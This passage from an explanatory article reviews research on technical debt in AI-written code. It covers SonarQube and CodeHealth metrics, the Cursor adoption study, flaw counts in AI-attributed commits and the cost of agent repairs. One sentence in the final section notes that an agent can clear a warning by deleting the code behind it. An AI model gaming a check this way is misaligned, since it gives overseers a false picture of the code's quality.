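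If the team keeps the default, the 30 minutes is just a fixed number for converting repair minutes per line into a percentage, not an estimate of anyone's work. The ratio still measures how densely flaws occur, but long-winded code gets a lower ratio for the same flaws. Suppose two agents do the same job, one in 10,000 lines and the other in 20,000, and SonarQube finds 300 flaws in each version that each take ten minutes to fix. The longer version has a ratio of 0.5%, half that of the shorter one, even though people have twice as much code to read.

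### CodeHealth

CodeHealth is a commercial score from CodeScene, a Swedish company that sells code-analysis software. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, explain that it is meant to reflect how hard the code is for a person to understand. For Java, the tool looks for 25 large-scale smells, such as duplicated code, or classes and functions that do far too much. It combines what it finds into a score for each file, from 1 (extremely poor) to 10 (excellent). CodeScene calls files that score 9 or above healthy and puts those below 4 in its alert band.

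SonarQube has hundreds of maintainability rules, many of them about naming and other conventions. CodeHealth ignores most of these conventions. It also does not divide by the number of lines, so code smells do not count for less in a long file.

The scale has a floor, however, and bad files have scores close to it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examined the files in 465 pull requests written by agents. Among the pull requests that scored below 4, the number of smells in the files ranged from 4 to 70. A team might remove dozens of smells from the worst of these and barely change the score.

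### How well the scores match expert judgment

*Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) provides the best check on these measures from before agents became common. Seventy professional developers from 17 companies made about 2,000 assessments of files from nine Java projects. At least three developers rated each file on a four-point scale for readability, ease of understanding, complexity, modularity and overall maintainability.

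The expert developers differed substantially on 17% of the files, and on average each matched the group's consensus only 70% of the time. No score can match every expert when they disagree, so the most a tool can be expected to do is reproduce their consensus.

Borg and colleagues used the 304 files from open-source projects, of which the experts had found 78% maintainable. They compared each measure with the experts' consensus using a statistic called AUC, which is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen file that the experts accepted above a randomly chosen one that they rejected. Random guessing would score 0.5. The other columns show how well each measure did when it was used to classify each file as maintainable or not.

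| Measure | AUC | Flagged files that experts had also rejected | Rejected files that the measure flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model trained on the dataset | 0.97 | 83% | 81% |
| CodeHealth below 9 | 0.95 | 89% | 77% |
| More than 275 lines of code | 0.95 | 87% | 71% |
| Maintainability Index below 20 | 0.89 | 64% | 55% |
| SonarQube repair time of 189 minutes or more | 0.86 | 75% | 50% |
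| Average human expert | 0.83 | – | – |
| SonarQube debt ratio above 5% | 0.60 | 11% | 12% |

The debt ratio did worse than chance. The experts had rejected 22% of the files, so a tool that flagged files at random would have been right about 22% of the time, twice as often as the ratio. The ratio did badly because it divides repair time by the length of the file. For example, SonarQube found three minor flaws in a five-line Java class, including an empty constructor (the code that sets up a new object), and estimated that they would take 35 minutes to repair. At 30 minutes per line, the five lines come to 150 minutes, so the ratio is 23% and the file gets a D. The experts considered the file maintainable, and it was also rated maintainable on every other measure in the comparison.

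This is a harsh test of a ratio that many teams use for whole programs, where tiny files matter less. But the total repair time, which involves no division, also missed half of the files the experts had rejected, even though Borg and colleagues chose the 189-minute cut-off because it worked best on these files. They also cite earlier studies by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, which found that SonarQube generally overestimates repair times. Its estimates of the principal are therefore doubtful as well as incomplete.

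CodeHealth did about as well as a model trained on the experts' own answers. The authors declare an interest in that result, since Tornhill founded CodeScene, Borg leads its research and Ezzouhri had been an intern there. But in the same table, counting lines gave the same AUC as CodeHealth and almost the same verdicts, which is awkward for the company.

That strongly supports the objection that these measures mostly track size. CodeHealth tracks size partly by design, because the number of lines is one of its inputs. In the agent-written pull requests that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues studied, the median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. Lower scores went with higher costs when AI agents reviewed the code, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size. They do not regard the link as spurious, because they think a file usually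 gets that long through the same poor design choices that CodeHealth detects.

This defence has some merit. If long files really are harder to maintain, a measure that tracks length reflects a real difference, and developers can at least use the smells to decide where to start, which they can't do with a line count. But the dataset records experts' opinions of files that nobody asked them to change. An expert may mark down a 1,500-line file on sight, and a five-line class looks harmless even if a dozen other files depend on it.

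### Principal without interest

*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, a review of software metrics by Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026), calls such proxies indicators. The reviewers stress that cyclomatic complexity indicates how complicated the code's structure is but is not a validated measure of maintainability. They share the worry that AI-generated code may score well and still be hard to extend. This is mostly a forecast. The CodeThread and SlopCodeBench experiments address whether the scores predict trouble when agents extend other agents' code.

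In the debt metaphor, all of these measures concern the principal. SonarQube estimates it directly, in minutes of repair time. The complexity scores, the Maintainability Index and CodeHealth don't estimate repair time, but they point to the code that probably needs the most work.

Even as an estimate of principal, SonarQube's figure covers only what its rules can detect. For most languages, the tool counts a passage as duplicated only if at least 100 successive symbols and words match across at least ten lines. In Java, the minimum is ten successive statements. A rounding rule takes a line or two, so SonarQube would not report the three copies in the billing module as duplicates. If another rule caught them, the tool would add that rule's standard repair time, perhaps ten minutes a copy. But the repair in the example would take two days, because somebody has to find out why the third copy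 rounds down.

None of these measures can be used to calculate interest, because the source file does not show how often people change the code or how much longer each change takes. Researchers have to study the changes themselves to measure it.

Tornhill and Borg did this in an earlier study of 39 companies' codebases, using records of how long development work took. Borg and colleagues report that developers in that study needed 124% more time to change files in CodeHealth's alert band than to change healthy ones, and that the alert files contained 15 times as many defects. This is the best evidence here that a low score goes with high interest, although it comes from the company that sells the score, and larger files would contain more defects in any case. The study also covers people's work on code before agents were common. A team that relies on the 124% today is assuming that the relationship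 still holds when an agent wrote the file, makes the change, or both.

Relationships of this kind can be unstable even within one project. Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner, in *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* (2023), tested 12 metrics of inheritance, coupling and duplication, which describe how the classes of a program depend on or repeat one another. In three open-source Java projects totalling more than a million lines, they calculated the metrics for the code as it stood just before each piece of maintenance and compared them with the number of lines developers revised. For every metric, higher values went with more work in some periods and less in others, and none was a good guide across all three projects. The researchers advise against using any of these metrics unless a team has recently checked it on its own project.

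They did not test CodeHealth or the complexity scores, so their result does not contradict the 124%. They acknowledge a weakness in their measure of effort, which assumes that every revised line takes about the same amount of work. If an engineer spent two days finding out why the third copy rounds down and then changed it, the data would show one revised line.

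## Cursor in 806 open-source projects: faster at first, more complex afterwards

To measure the interest on technical debt, researchers have to follow later work on the same programs for months. They can do this with open-source projects on GitHub because the history of changes is public. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used that history to study 806 projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor. The projects added code faster for a month or two, but their code also became more complex and stayed that way after the extra speed had gone.

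Teams that use Cursor often save a file of instructions for it in the project, such as coding conventions. The researchers treated the first appearance of such a file as the date of adoption, which for most projects fell between August 2024 and March 2025. They measured each project every month from January 2024 to August 2025. Cursor gained a coding agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so the results cover both chat and agent use.

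### Comparing adopters with similar projects

A project's code usually grows more complex over time with or without AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate Cursor's effect. He et al. therefore picked 1,380 similar projects with no sign of Cursor as controls. They used each project's age and recent activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor in a given month, then matched each adopter with three controls that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language.

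The study used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an adopter's total cognitive complexity across the program rises by 50%, from 2,000 to 3,000, while a matched project's rises by 20%, from 1,000 to 1,200. If the adopter's would also have risen by 20% without Cursor, it would have reached 2,400. The actual total of 3,000 is 25% higher, and that 25% is the estimated effect of Cursor.

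The method allows the two projects to start at different levels but assumes that they would have grown at the same rate without Cursor. This assumption matters because the match was far from perfect. Before adoption, the adopters averaged 1,057 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and 1,076 pull requests, while the controls averaged 335 and 266. Nobody can observe how the adopters would have grown without Cursor, but the researchers found no significant divergence between the groups in the months before adoption.

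That check can't rule out a coincidence in timing. A team might install Cursor in the same month it starts work on a large new feature. The project would then add a lot of code for a month or two and end up more complex, even if Cursor made no difference.

Hundreds of projects adopted Cursor in different months, so the researchers could not use a single before-and-after comparison with the controls. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to data from the controls and from the adopters' months before adoption. They used the model to predict each adopter's later months without Cursor, then averaged the differences between the predictions and the actual results.

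They did this with natural logarithms, because a difference between two logarithms corresponds to a ratio. In the example above, the adopter's logarithm rises by 0.405 and the control's by 0.182. The difference is 0.223, and *e*^0.223 is 1.25, or 25% more. The study's coefficient for complexity was 0.3481, and *e*^0.3481 is 1.416, so complexity was 41.6% higher than the model predicted without Cursor.

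### What changed after adoption

The adopters added 28.6% more lines of code per month than predicted, averaged over the whole period after adoption. Nearly all of this gain came in the first one or two months, and then they returned to about their usual rate. The number of commits hardly changed.

SonarQube warnings rose by 30.3% and cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. Duplication did not change significantly, although SonarQube would have missed copies as short as the billing module's rounding rule.

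Most of the additional warnings seem to concern style and maintenance. In a sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopters, new breaches of naming conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, and new warnings about overcomplicated code rose from 8 to 23. Security warnings rose only from about 2 to 4. Warnings about outdated programming interfaces fell from 18 to 13, perhaps because the models were trained on recent code. This breakdown is much weaker evidence than the main comparison because it has no control group and covers only the warnings that were still available.

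The quality results also depend heavily on the statistical method. The researchers tried two alternatives to the method described above. Two-way fixed effects is an older regression method that can give biased results when projects adopt at different times. The cohort method estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and averages the results.

| Outcome | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Cohort method |
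|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +17.8% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Duplicated-line density | +7.0% (not significant) | +1.6% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |

Adopters added more code under all three methods, but the cohort method shows no rise in warnings or complexity. He's team suggest that many monthly groups, with fewer than 100 projects each, were too small to reveal a real effect. Small groups can't be the whole explanation, because the cohort method's standard error for complexity implies a 95% range of roughly −23% to +20%, which is well below the 41.6% rise. Another possible reason is that the cohort method adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, while the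 other two also adjust for later changes, such as the number of contributors. The team prefer the main method because it makes fuller use of the data and avoids the older method's bias, but they advise caution about the quality results and admit that they can't settle the disagreement.

### Larger programs or more tangled ones?

SonarQube adds up the complexity of all the code in a project, so the total rises when a team adds functions, even if they are as simple as the existing ones. The 41.6% increase could therefore mean that Cursor's users wrote more code, more complicated code, or both.

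The researchers built a second model to distinguish between these possibilities. It relates a project's warnings or complexity in a given month to the previous month's level, the growth of the code, and whether the project had adopted Cursor. Fast work can create debt, and debt can slow down work, so to help separate cause from effect they used older values of these measures, which the current month's events could not have affected.

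Most of the rise in warnings came from growth in the amount of code, so a team that wrote as much code without Cursor would probably have had a similar number. Complexity, however, was still about 9% higher than in projects with similar growth and no Cursor. The second model controls for the previous month's complexity, so a 9% effect in one month could build up over several. The 9% is therefore not the part of the 41.6% that remains after removing the effect of size.

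*Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by a separate team, measured the complexity of functions instead of whole programs in 603 projects that had adopted agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. Cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in Python, which the paper describes as a quarter of the earlier estimate. Cyclomatic complexity per function rose by 3 to 4% across all languages.

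The 11% is probably the better guide to how much harder a typical function has become to read, because the 41.6% also reflects how much more code there is. A maintainer changing one function will mainly notice that it is harder to read, but one learning the whole program will also have more code to read.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether fewer new volunteers were joining projects, as might happen if the added complexity had made code much harder to follow. They found no significant decline in the number of newcomers, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before. This is reassuring but only indirect evidence about maintenance, since newcomers may now use AI to make sense of unfamiliar code.

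Function scores also miss problems in how the parts of a program depend on one another. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applied the main method from the Cursor study to 74 Java projects that had adopted AI agents, mostly Claude Code, and 77 controls. It counted architectural smells, such as two packages that each depend on the other. Over about six months the adopters' code grew 12.8% more than the controls', but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%, which was not significant.

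The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam point out that this was only because the number of lines grew. A company could still easily advertise the drop as an improvement in architecture. SonarQube's debt ratio has the same weakness. Their result also doesn't rule out some harm, since the 95% range for the change in the number of smells runs from about −8% to +11%. Some of the largest projects, where architecture probably matters most, were missing because the analysis tool ran out of memory.

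Larsen and Moghaddam also compare the Cursor study's 30% rise in warnings with its 28.6% rise in lines added, and conclude that the code got slightly worse per line. The comparison doesn't work because the 28.6% is the rise in lines added each month, not the growth in the programs' total size.

### Did the extra complexity slow later work?

He and colleagues also used the second model in the other direction and found that projects with more complexity or more warnings in one month added fewer lines in the next. The coefficients were −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings.

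Because the variables are in logarithms, doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a drop of 39%. Doubling the warnings reduces the lines added by 33%. One version of the paper reports these drops as 64.5% and 50.3%, but those figures do not follow from the coefficients.

The paper's break-even calculation supports the smaller losses. The researchers estimate that Cursor, with everything else held constant, raises lines added by 184%, to 2.84 times the usual rate. They calculate that a 328% rise in complexity, to 4.28 times its starting level, would cancel this gain. These figures match a coefficient of −0.718 almost exactly. If doubling complexity cut output by 64.5%, a rise of only about 100% would cancel the gain.

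Applying the same coefficient to the 41.6% rise in complexity gives a loss of about 22%. A team that would otherwise have added 10,000 lines in a month would add about 7,800. The 30.3% rise in warnings gives a loss of 14%. The two losses can't be added together, because they come from separate models and because overcomplicated code triggers many of the warnings.

This is much closer to measuring the interest on technical debt than any complexity score is, because it concerns later work on the same projects. It supports the debt metaphor's fourth claim, that debt slows later changes. But lines added are a poor measure of work, since a week spent merging duplicated code would count as slow. Projects also tend to need less new code as they mature, which is when they are most complex. The model adjusts for lasting differences between projects and for the previous month's output, but may not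 fully remove the effect of this pattern.

### Did developers stop using Cursor?

The break-even calculation also shows that debt can't be the main reason the speed gain disappeared. Complexity would have had to rise by 328% to cancel the gain, but it rose by about 42%. The researchers think many developers may have tried Cursor with enthusiasm, become frustrated when it did poorly on harder tasks, and given it up. They could not detect this, because the instruction file stays in the project even if nobody opens Cursor again.

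*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. The study covered 1,240 open-source projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI assistants alongside the code. In the first month after adoption, 32.8% of commits included a saved conversation. The share fell to 16.1% by six months and 4.4% by twelve. Among 114 more mature projects, there was also a short burst of commits after adoption, followed by a significant decline.

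The fall in saved conversations may exaggerate how many developers stopped using the assistant, since a developer can keep using it without saving the records. The projects were also very small, most with a single active contributor, and many may have been finished or abandoned.

Fang and colleagues found no reliable change in bug fixes, testing or the failure rate of automated checks, so whatever happened to the code's complexity, there was no clear rise in defects. Developers did take longer to resolve reported issues, averaging 29 days instead of 11. Technical debt could have slowed them down, or the delay could be another sign that people were losing interest in their projects.

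Abandonment would explain why the speed gain faded, but not why complexity rose. An early check by He's team suggests that actual use of Cursor contributed to the rise. Some of the effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's instructions also made at least 80% of the commits. Both explanations could also be true, since developers may have given up on Cursor partly because it struggled with the complicated code it had helped them write. They would then have had to maintain that code without it.

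Employees are less free than volunteers to give up a tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Their output rose by about 12% when they adopted the tools and nearly doubled after months of use, with the smallest gain in the company's older repositories. In the Cursor study, by contrast, the open-source projects gained speed only briefly, which may have as much to do with how volunteers use a tool as with the code it produces.

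### Later agents and different kinds of project

Three researchers from the Cursor study repeated the analysis with more autonomous tools in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026). They studied projects that had received pull requests from agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Most adopted the agents in spring and summer 2025, and the data run to November of that year. The researchers separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor.

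| Change after adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool (401 projects) | Project already used an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Complexity rose in both groups by about as much as it had with Cursor. This supports the Cursor finding with newer tools, but Agarwal and colleagues used the same main method, so their result does not settle the disagreement between methods in the original study. In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was already significantly higher two months before the first pull request from an agent, so the agent can't have caused that early increase.

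The results for speed complicate the case for interest on technical debt. Where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity was about 49% higher by the fifth month, yet the teams were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected throughout the first six months. If the added complexity was slowing them down, the agents' speed more than made up for it. In the other group, lines added had fallen to about 61% below the expected level by the sixth month. Heavy interest would produce a drop like this, but the group had only 117 projects and 73 controls, and the earlier rise in complexity makes the comparison less trustworthy.

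Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, asked whether written instructions for the agents make a difference. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 52.7% if the team had not saved instructions or settings for AI tools in the project, and by 26.7% if it had.

The evidence that instruction files work is weak, though a team could write one in an afternoon. Only 3.8% of the projects with these files had saved one before the month they adopted an agent, and careful teams may be more likely both to write instructions and to review code properly. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. All 806 projects in the Cursor study also had an instruction file, which is how the researchers found them, and their complexity still rose by 41.6%.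 Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their result as a hypothesis to test, and suggest that teams with instructions may also have used better models.

Project size may also matter. Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI’s Hidden Cost*, analysed 1,091 open-source Python projects with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in a measure before and after a chosen date. After the spread of generative AI, debt in the code grew faster in small and medium projects. In large projects, debt in the code stayed stable, architectural debt fell faster than before, and design debt increased.

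If this pattern is real, the Cursor study's average hides important differences, and a company with a million-line system should not expect a 41.6% rise in complexity. Large projects may have stricter reviewers, or new code may make up a smaller share of the total. But an interrupted time series alone can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at about the same time, which is why He's team used controls. In the large projects, one kind of debt fell while another rose, so a single debt score also looks inadequate.

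He's team found broadly similar results in JavaScript and TypeScript, Python, and Go, but had too few projects in Java, C++ or Rust to test those languages. They studied only open-source software, where volunteers may review code less consistently than companies with mandatory checks do. The tools have improved greatly since the data ended in August 2025. Warnings and complexity already rose slightly less in projects that adopted Cursor after it gained an agent, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had improved or because different kinds of project had adopted the tool later.

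## Flaws in 302,579 AI-attributed commits, and how many were repaired

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) followed individual commits, whereas the Cursor study and its successors measured whole projects and could not show which lines AI had written or what became of them. It found that 302,579 commits carrying the name of an AI tool had added 484,366 flaws. About 23% of those flaws were still in the latest versions of the projects. These figures come from the paper's October 2026 version, and earlier versions give different ones.

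### Tracing a flaw to a commit

Coding agents often leave their names in a project's history. For example, Copilot's agent has its own GitHub account, and some tools add a line to the commit message listing the AI as a co-author. Liu's team wrote rules to detect these traces in account names, author names, email addresses and commit messages. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026, kept projects with at least 100 stars and some Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, and applied the rules to each project's whole history. The final dataset covers 6,299 projects and five tools. Claude and Copilot account for 85% of the commits.

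Two of the researchers checked 100 commits by hand and confirmed the AI attribution for 99; the project containing the other commit was no longer available. The labels are therefore reliable, but they show only that an AI tool took part, since a developer may have edited the code before committing it. The rules also miss code that someone pasted from a chat window without disclosing it.

For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis on the changed files as they stood just before and just after it, using Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security. Comparing the number of warnings would undercount new flaws, because a commit that fixes three and adds five raises the total by only two. Old warnings can also look new if the commit inserts lines above them and changes their line numbers. The researchers therefore paired warnings that had the same rule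 and message and roughly the same position. An unpaired warning in the later version counted as a new flaw only if it was on a line the commit had changed. An unpaired warning in the earlier version counted as fixed.

To see whether a flaw had survived, the researchers ran the tools again on the project's latest version. They tracked the file through any renames and checked whether similar lines of code broke the same rule.

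One of the flaws comes from ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. A commit by Claude Code included these lines:

```
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

The program tries to read a file of saved information. If anything goes wrong, such as the file being missing, damaged or locked, the last two lines make the program carry on without reporting the problem. The warning appeared only after the commit, on a line that the commit had changed, so it counted as a new code smell.

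This smell could easily lead to interest. If a user's records went missing, the maintainer would have no error message to start from and might spend an afternoon finding the cause. However, the project fixed the code within hours, in a commit that responded to an automated reviewer's comments. The flaw is one of the 484,366, but it probably caused very little extra work.

### What the tools counted as debt

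Only 27,677 of the commits, or 9.1%, added any flaw that the detection tools could find. Those commits, which probably include some very large ones, added an average of 17.5 flaws each. The share of commits with a flaw ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. These shares are a poor guide to which AI tool writes better code, because people may use the tools for different work and the researchers counted flaws per commit, not per line.

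| Kind of flaw | Number added | Share of total | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every error, as in ArchiveBox |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a variable that nothing defines |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path that an attacker might redirect |

The researchers examined 99 of the flaws and judged that 14 were not real problems. If that rate holds throughout, roughly 68,000 of the 484,366 are false alarms. The sample contained only code that the tools had flagged, so it can't show how many flaws the tools missed.

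At least 70,000 of the flaws, about 14%, are variables, arguments or imports that the program never uses. Deleting an unused variable takes seconds, and leaving it in place slows each reader slightly. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, Claude added an unused variable and the maintainer removed it the next day. Under the 2025 manifesto's rule that a problem without interest is not debt, most unused variables would hardly count as debt. But an unused variable may be left over from a step that the agent never finished, and a careful reader might spend some time ruling that out.

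The correctness flaws fit the 2016 definition of technical debt badly for a different reason. The definition concerns code that works but is hard to change, whereas more than 80% of these flaws are names that the code uses but never defines, which usually makes the program fail when it reaches that line. Users can see this kind of defect. Devin added one to Firecrawl, a tool for collecting text from websites, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Liu and colleagues chose broad categories that they could measure the same way across thousands of projects, and they acknowledge that their tools can't detect debt in a program's architecture. Their total is best read as a count of warnings, some of which are debt.

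### Surviving flaws and repaired ones

The researchers could follow 464,900 of the flaws, and 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version. Age made little difference, with 22.8% of flaws more than nine months old remaining, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If developers were steadily fixing old flaws, a smaller share of the older ones should have remained. Perhaps people remove most flaws soon after the commit and then leave the rest alone, but the older and newer flaws also come from different projects and versions of the tools.

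A flaw can disappear without being repaired if someone deletes the file or rewrites the function, so the survival rate partly reflects how long agents' code lasts.

The tracking also makes mistakes. The accuracy rates that the researchers report for their hand-checked sample imply that the tracking missed 9 of the 48 flaws still present, and wrongly reported 6 of the 51 that had gone as still present. The second kind of error matters more in the full dataset, because most flaws there had gone. Correcting for both would lower the survival rate from 22.7% to about 16%. But nearly half of the flaws in the sample had survived, about twice the share in the full dataset, so the sample may not be typical enough to support the correction.

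People quote the paper's survival rate more often than its count of code smells, which is more favourable to AI. The AI-attributed commits added 432,748 code smells but removed 439,817, a net reduction of 7,069. However, they added more correctness flaws than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security flaws as they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that smells follow simple, repetitive patterns, while the other two kinds of flaw require an understanding of what the program does when it runs.

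The paper also found that the number of surviving AI-written flaws rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. This total counts the flaws that AI commits added and nobody removed, so it will rise as AI use grows. It doesn't subtract the older smells that the same commits removed, so a project could contain hundreds of surviving smells from AI and still have fewer smells than before.

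The method may make the totals for smells added and removed look more alike than they should. If an agent moves a function with ten smells into another file, the researchers would probably record ten repairs and ten new flaws, though nothing had improved. The difference of 7,069 is also only 1.6% of the smells removed, which is small compared with the rate of false alarms. The result counts against the idea that AI commits are filling these projects with smells, but it is weak evidence that the commits are reducing them.

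### The missing comparison with people

The paper has no human comparison group, so readers can't tell whether 9.1% is high. Liu and colleagues deliberately left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a group of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. They cite research from before AI tools were common, by Tufano and others, which found that smells in human-written code can also linger for a long time.

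Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to avoid this problem by using old commits. They will draw on 450 mature open-source projects with more than 628,000 recorded issues (bug reports and change requests). They will select issues that a developer resolved before 2021 and restore each project to its state just before the fix. An agent will then write its own fix from the issue description and the restored code, without access to the later history. This will pair each human change with an agent's change for the same issue.

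The researchers will run three models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, inside the same open-source agent. They will score the agent's and the developers' versions of each fix on 110 measures of maintainability, using the tools SonarQube, CodeScene and Understand. They want to know whether the agents change the same parts of the program as the developers did, whether the agents' fixes add more debt, and whether that debt builds up faster from one release to the next. They expect the agents to do worse than the developers on debt.

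The paper, from September 2026, is a registered report and has no results yet. Researchers publish the hypotheses and methods of a registered report before collecting data so that they can't change them to suit the findings.

The design is much better suited than Liu's to comparing agents with people, but it has weaknesses. The models have probably seen many of these projects in training, including the developers' own fixes, which could make the agents look more like people than they would on new work. The plan excludes files that can't be parsed, but it describes no test of whether an agent's fix resolves the issue, and a fix that does too little may well score better than one that works. To estimate debt over several releases, the researchers will add up the differences between the paired fixes and apply them to the project's real history, so the agent will never work on code it wrote earlier,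 which is the situation the CodeThread and SlopCodeBench experiments examine. Coppola and colleagues describe the result as a first-order approximation.

### More copying and less refactoring at GitClear

GitClear and GitKraken's analysis of 623 million code changes is less favourable to AI. LeadDev reports these changes, most of them measured against 2023 or an unspecified period before AI:

| Measure | Change by 2026 |
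|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Moved lines, a sign of refactoring | −70% |
| Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year | −74% |

The rise in hidden errors agrees with Liu's finding that catching every error was the most common flaw. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, explains that working out which inputs a function might receive takes time and tokens, so AI writes code that never raises an error whatever the input. Maintainers later have to work out which error handling is there for a reason, and that extra work is, in the strict sense, interest on technical debt.

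Different definitions of duplication may also explain why the Cursor study found no significant increase. SonarQube generally ignores copies shorter than ten lines, while GitClear counts copies of five lines.

Both companies benefit if managers worry about these trends. GitClear sells code analytics, and its product page, *Best Free Developer-Friendly Analytics*, offers to show customers how much duplication AI assistants and junior developers are adding to their code. In another joint report, *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, the two companies offer to produce the same data for readers' own teams.

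The more serious problem is that the 2026 analysis compares two periods without a control group. GitClear classed only a quarter of the commits as AI-assisted. If those commits contained a quarter of the changes, and the other commits moved as much code as before, moved code could have fallen by at most 25%, even if the AI-assisted commits moved none, but it fell by 70%. Either AI-assisted commits are much larger than the others, or many of them are unlabeled, or people changed how they work for reasons that may have little to do with AI.

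The trend also began before most coding agents existed. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, a summary of its research, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. GitClear acknowledges there that heavy AI users' much higher output partly reflects who those users are, and the same caution should apply to its figures on quality. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication was rising more slowly than before.

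*The State of AI Impact in Engineering*, by another vendor, DX, reports that DX's score for how easily developers can understand their code rose by 3.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while developers' confidence that a change would not cause a failure fell by 6.1%. The two measures used to move together. An assistant that explains unfamiliar code could raise the first score without making the code safer to change.

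### If agents make repair cheap

Some of this debt may not matter if agents can also repair it, because the repairs might then cost only a few cents of computing.

Recent prices support this for simple flaws. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested how well three of Anthropic's models repaired breaches of coding rules, with and without feedback from an external checker. The average cost per change ranged from 6 cents to $1.73. With the feedback, the mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 made a repair that compiled in 90% of its runs, at 17 cents per run. At that price, an agent could attempt to repair all 300 flaws in the earlier SonarQube example, which came to 50 hours of work, for $51.

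An agent can also remove a warning by deleting the code that caused it. The researchers therefore added a check for deletions, and this check accounted for 13% to 42% of the extra cost of the feedback. Liu's before-and-after method has no such check, so some of the 439,817 smells it counted as removed may have disappeared only because the code was deleted.

Breaches of coding rules are easier to repair than the rest of the debt. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits that agents made to real Java projects. The agent had set out to refactor in 26.1% of the commits. Those commits made classes slightly smaller and less complex but did not consistently reduce the number of known code smells.

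Minor edits, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's. The difference is small, so a preference for cosmetic changes probably doesn't explain why agents were poor at removing smells. People are not especially good at it either. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cedrim and others in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed a smell and more than 30% introduced one.

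Telling the agent what is wrong with the code helps, but not in every case. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor each of 24,620 short programs from coding competitions twice, once using only its own judgment and once with access to CodeScene's tool. With the tool, the agent could get a list of smells and a CodeHealth score, edit the program, and check it again. A refactoring succeeded if the program compiled, passed tests that the agent could not see, and had a higher CodeHealth score than before.

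The tool raised the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the programming language. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the agent was working towards the score the researchers used to judge it. Borg also works for CodeScene. The guided agent used three to five times as many tokens and introduced some new code smells by making parts of the program depend on one another.

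The tool's effect depended heavily on how healthy the program was at the start. It raised the success rate by as much as 34 points in healthier programs. In programs with a CodeHealth score below 4.9 in C++ or 7.1 in Python, it lowered the success rate, because the agent attempted larger changes and broke the program more often. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found a similar pattern in 5,000 Python files, where AI refactoring was more likely to preserve a program's behaviour if the code was already healthy.

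This is a problem for the argument that repair is cheap, since the files with the most debt are the ones a company most needs to repair. The thresholds will probably not last, because Hagatulah and colleagues used a small open model that runs on a single graphics processor, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The researchers also warn against applying their figures elsewhere. However, competition programs come with thorough tests and fit in one file, and a billing system may have neither advantage.

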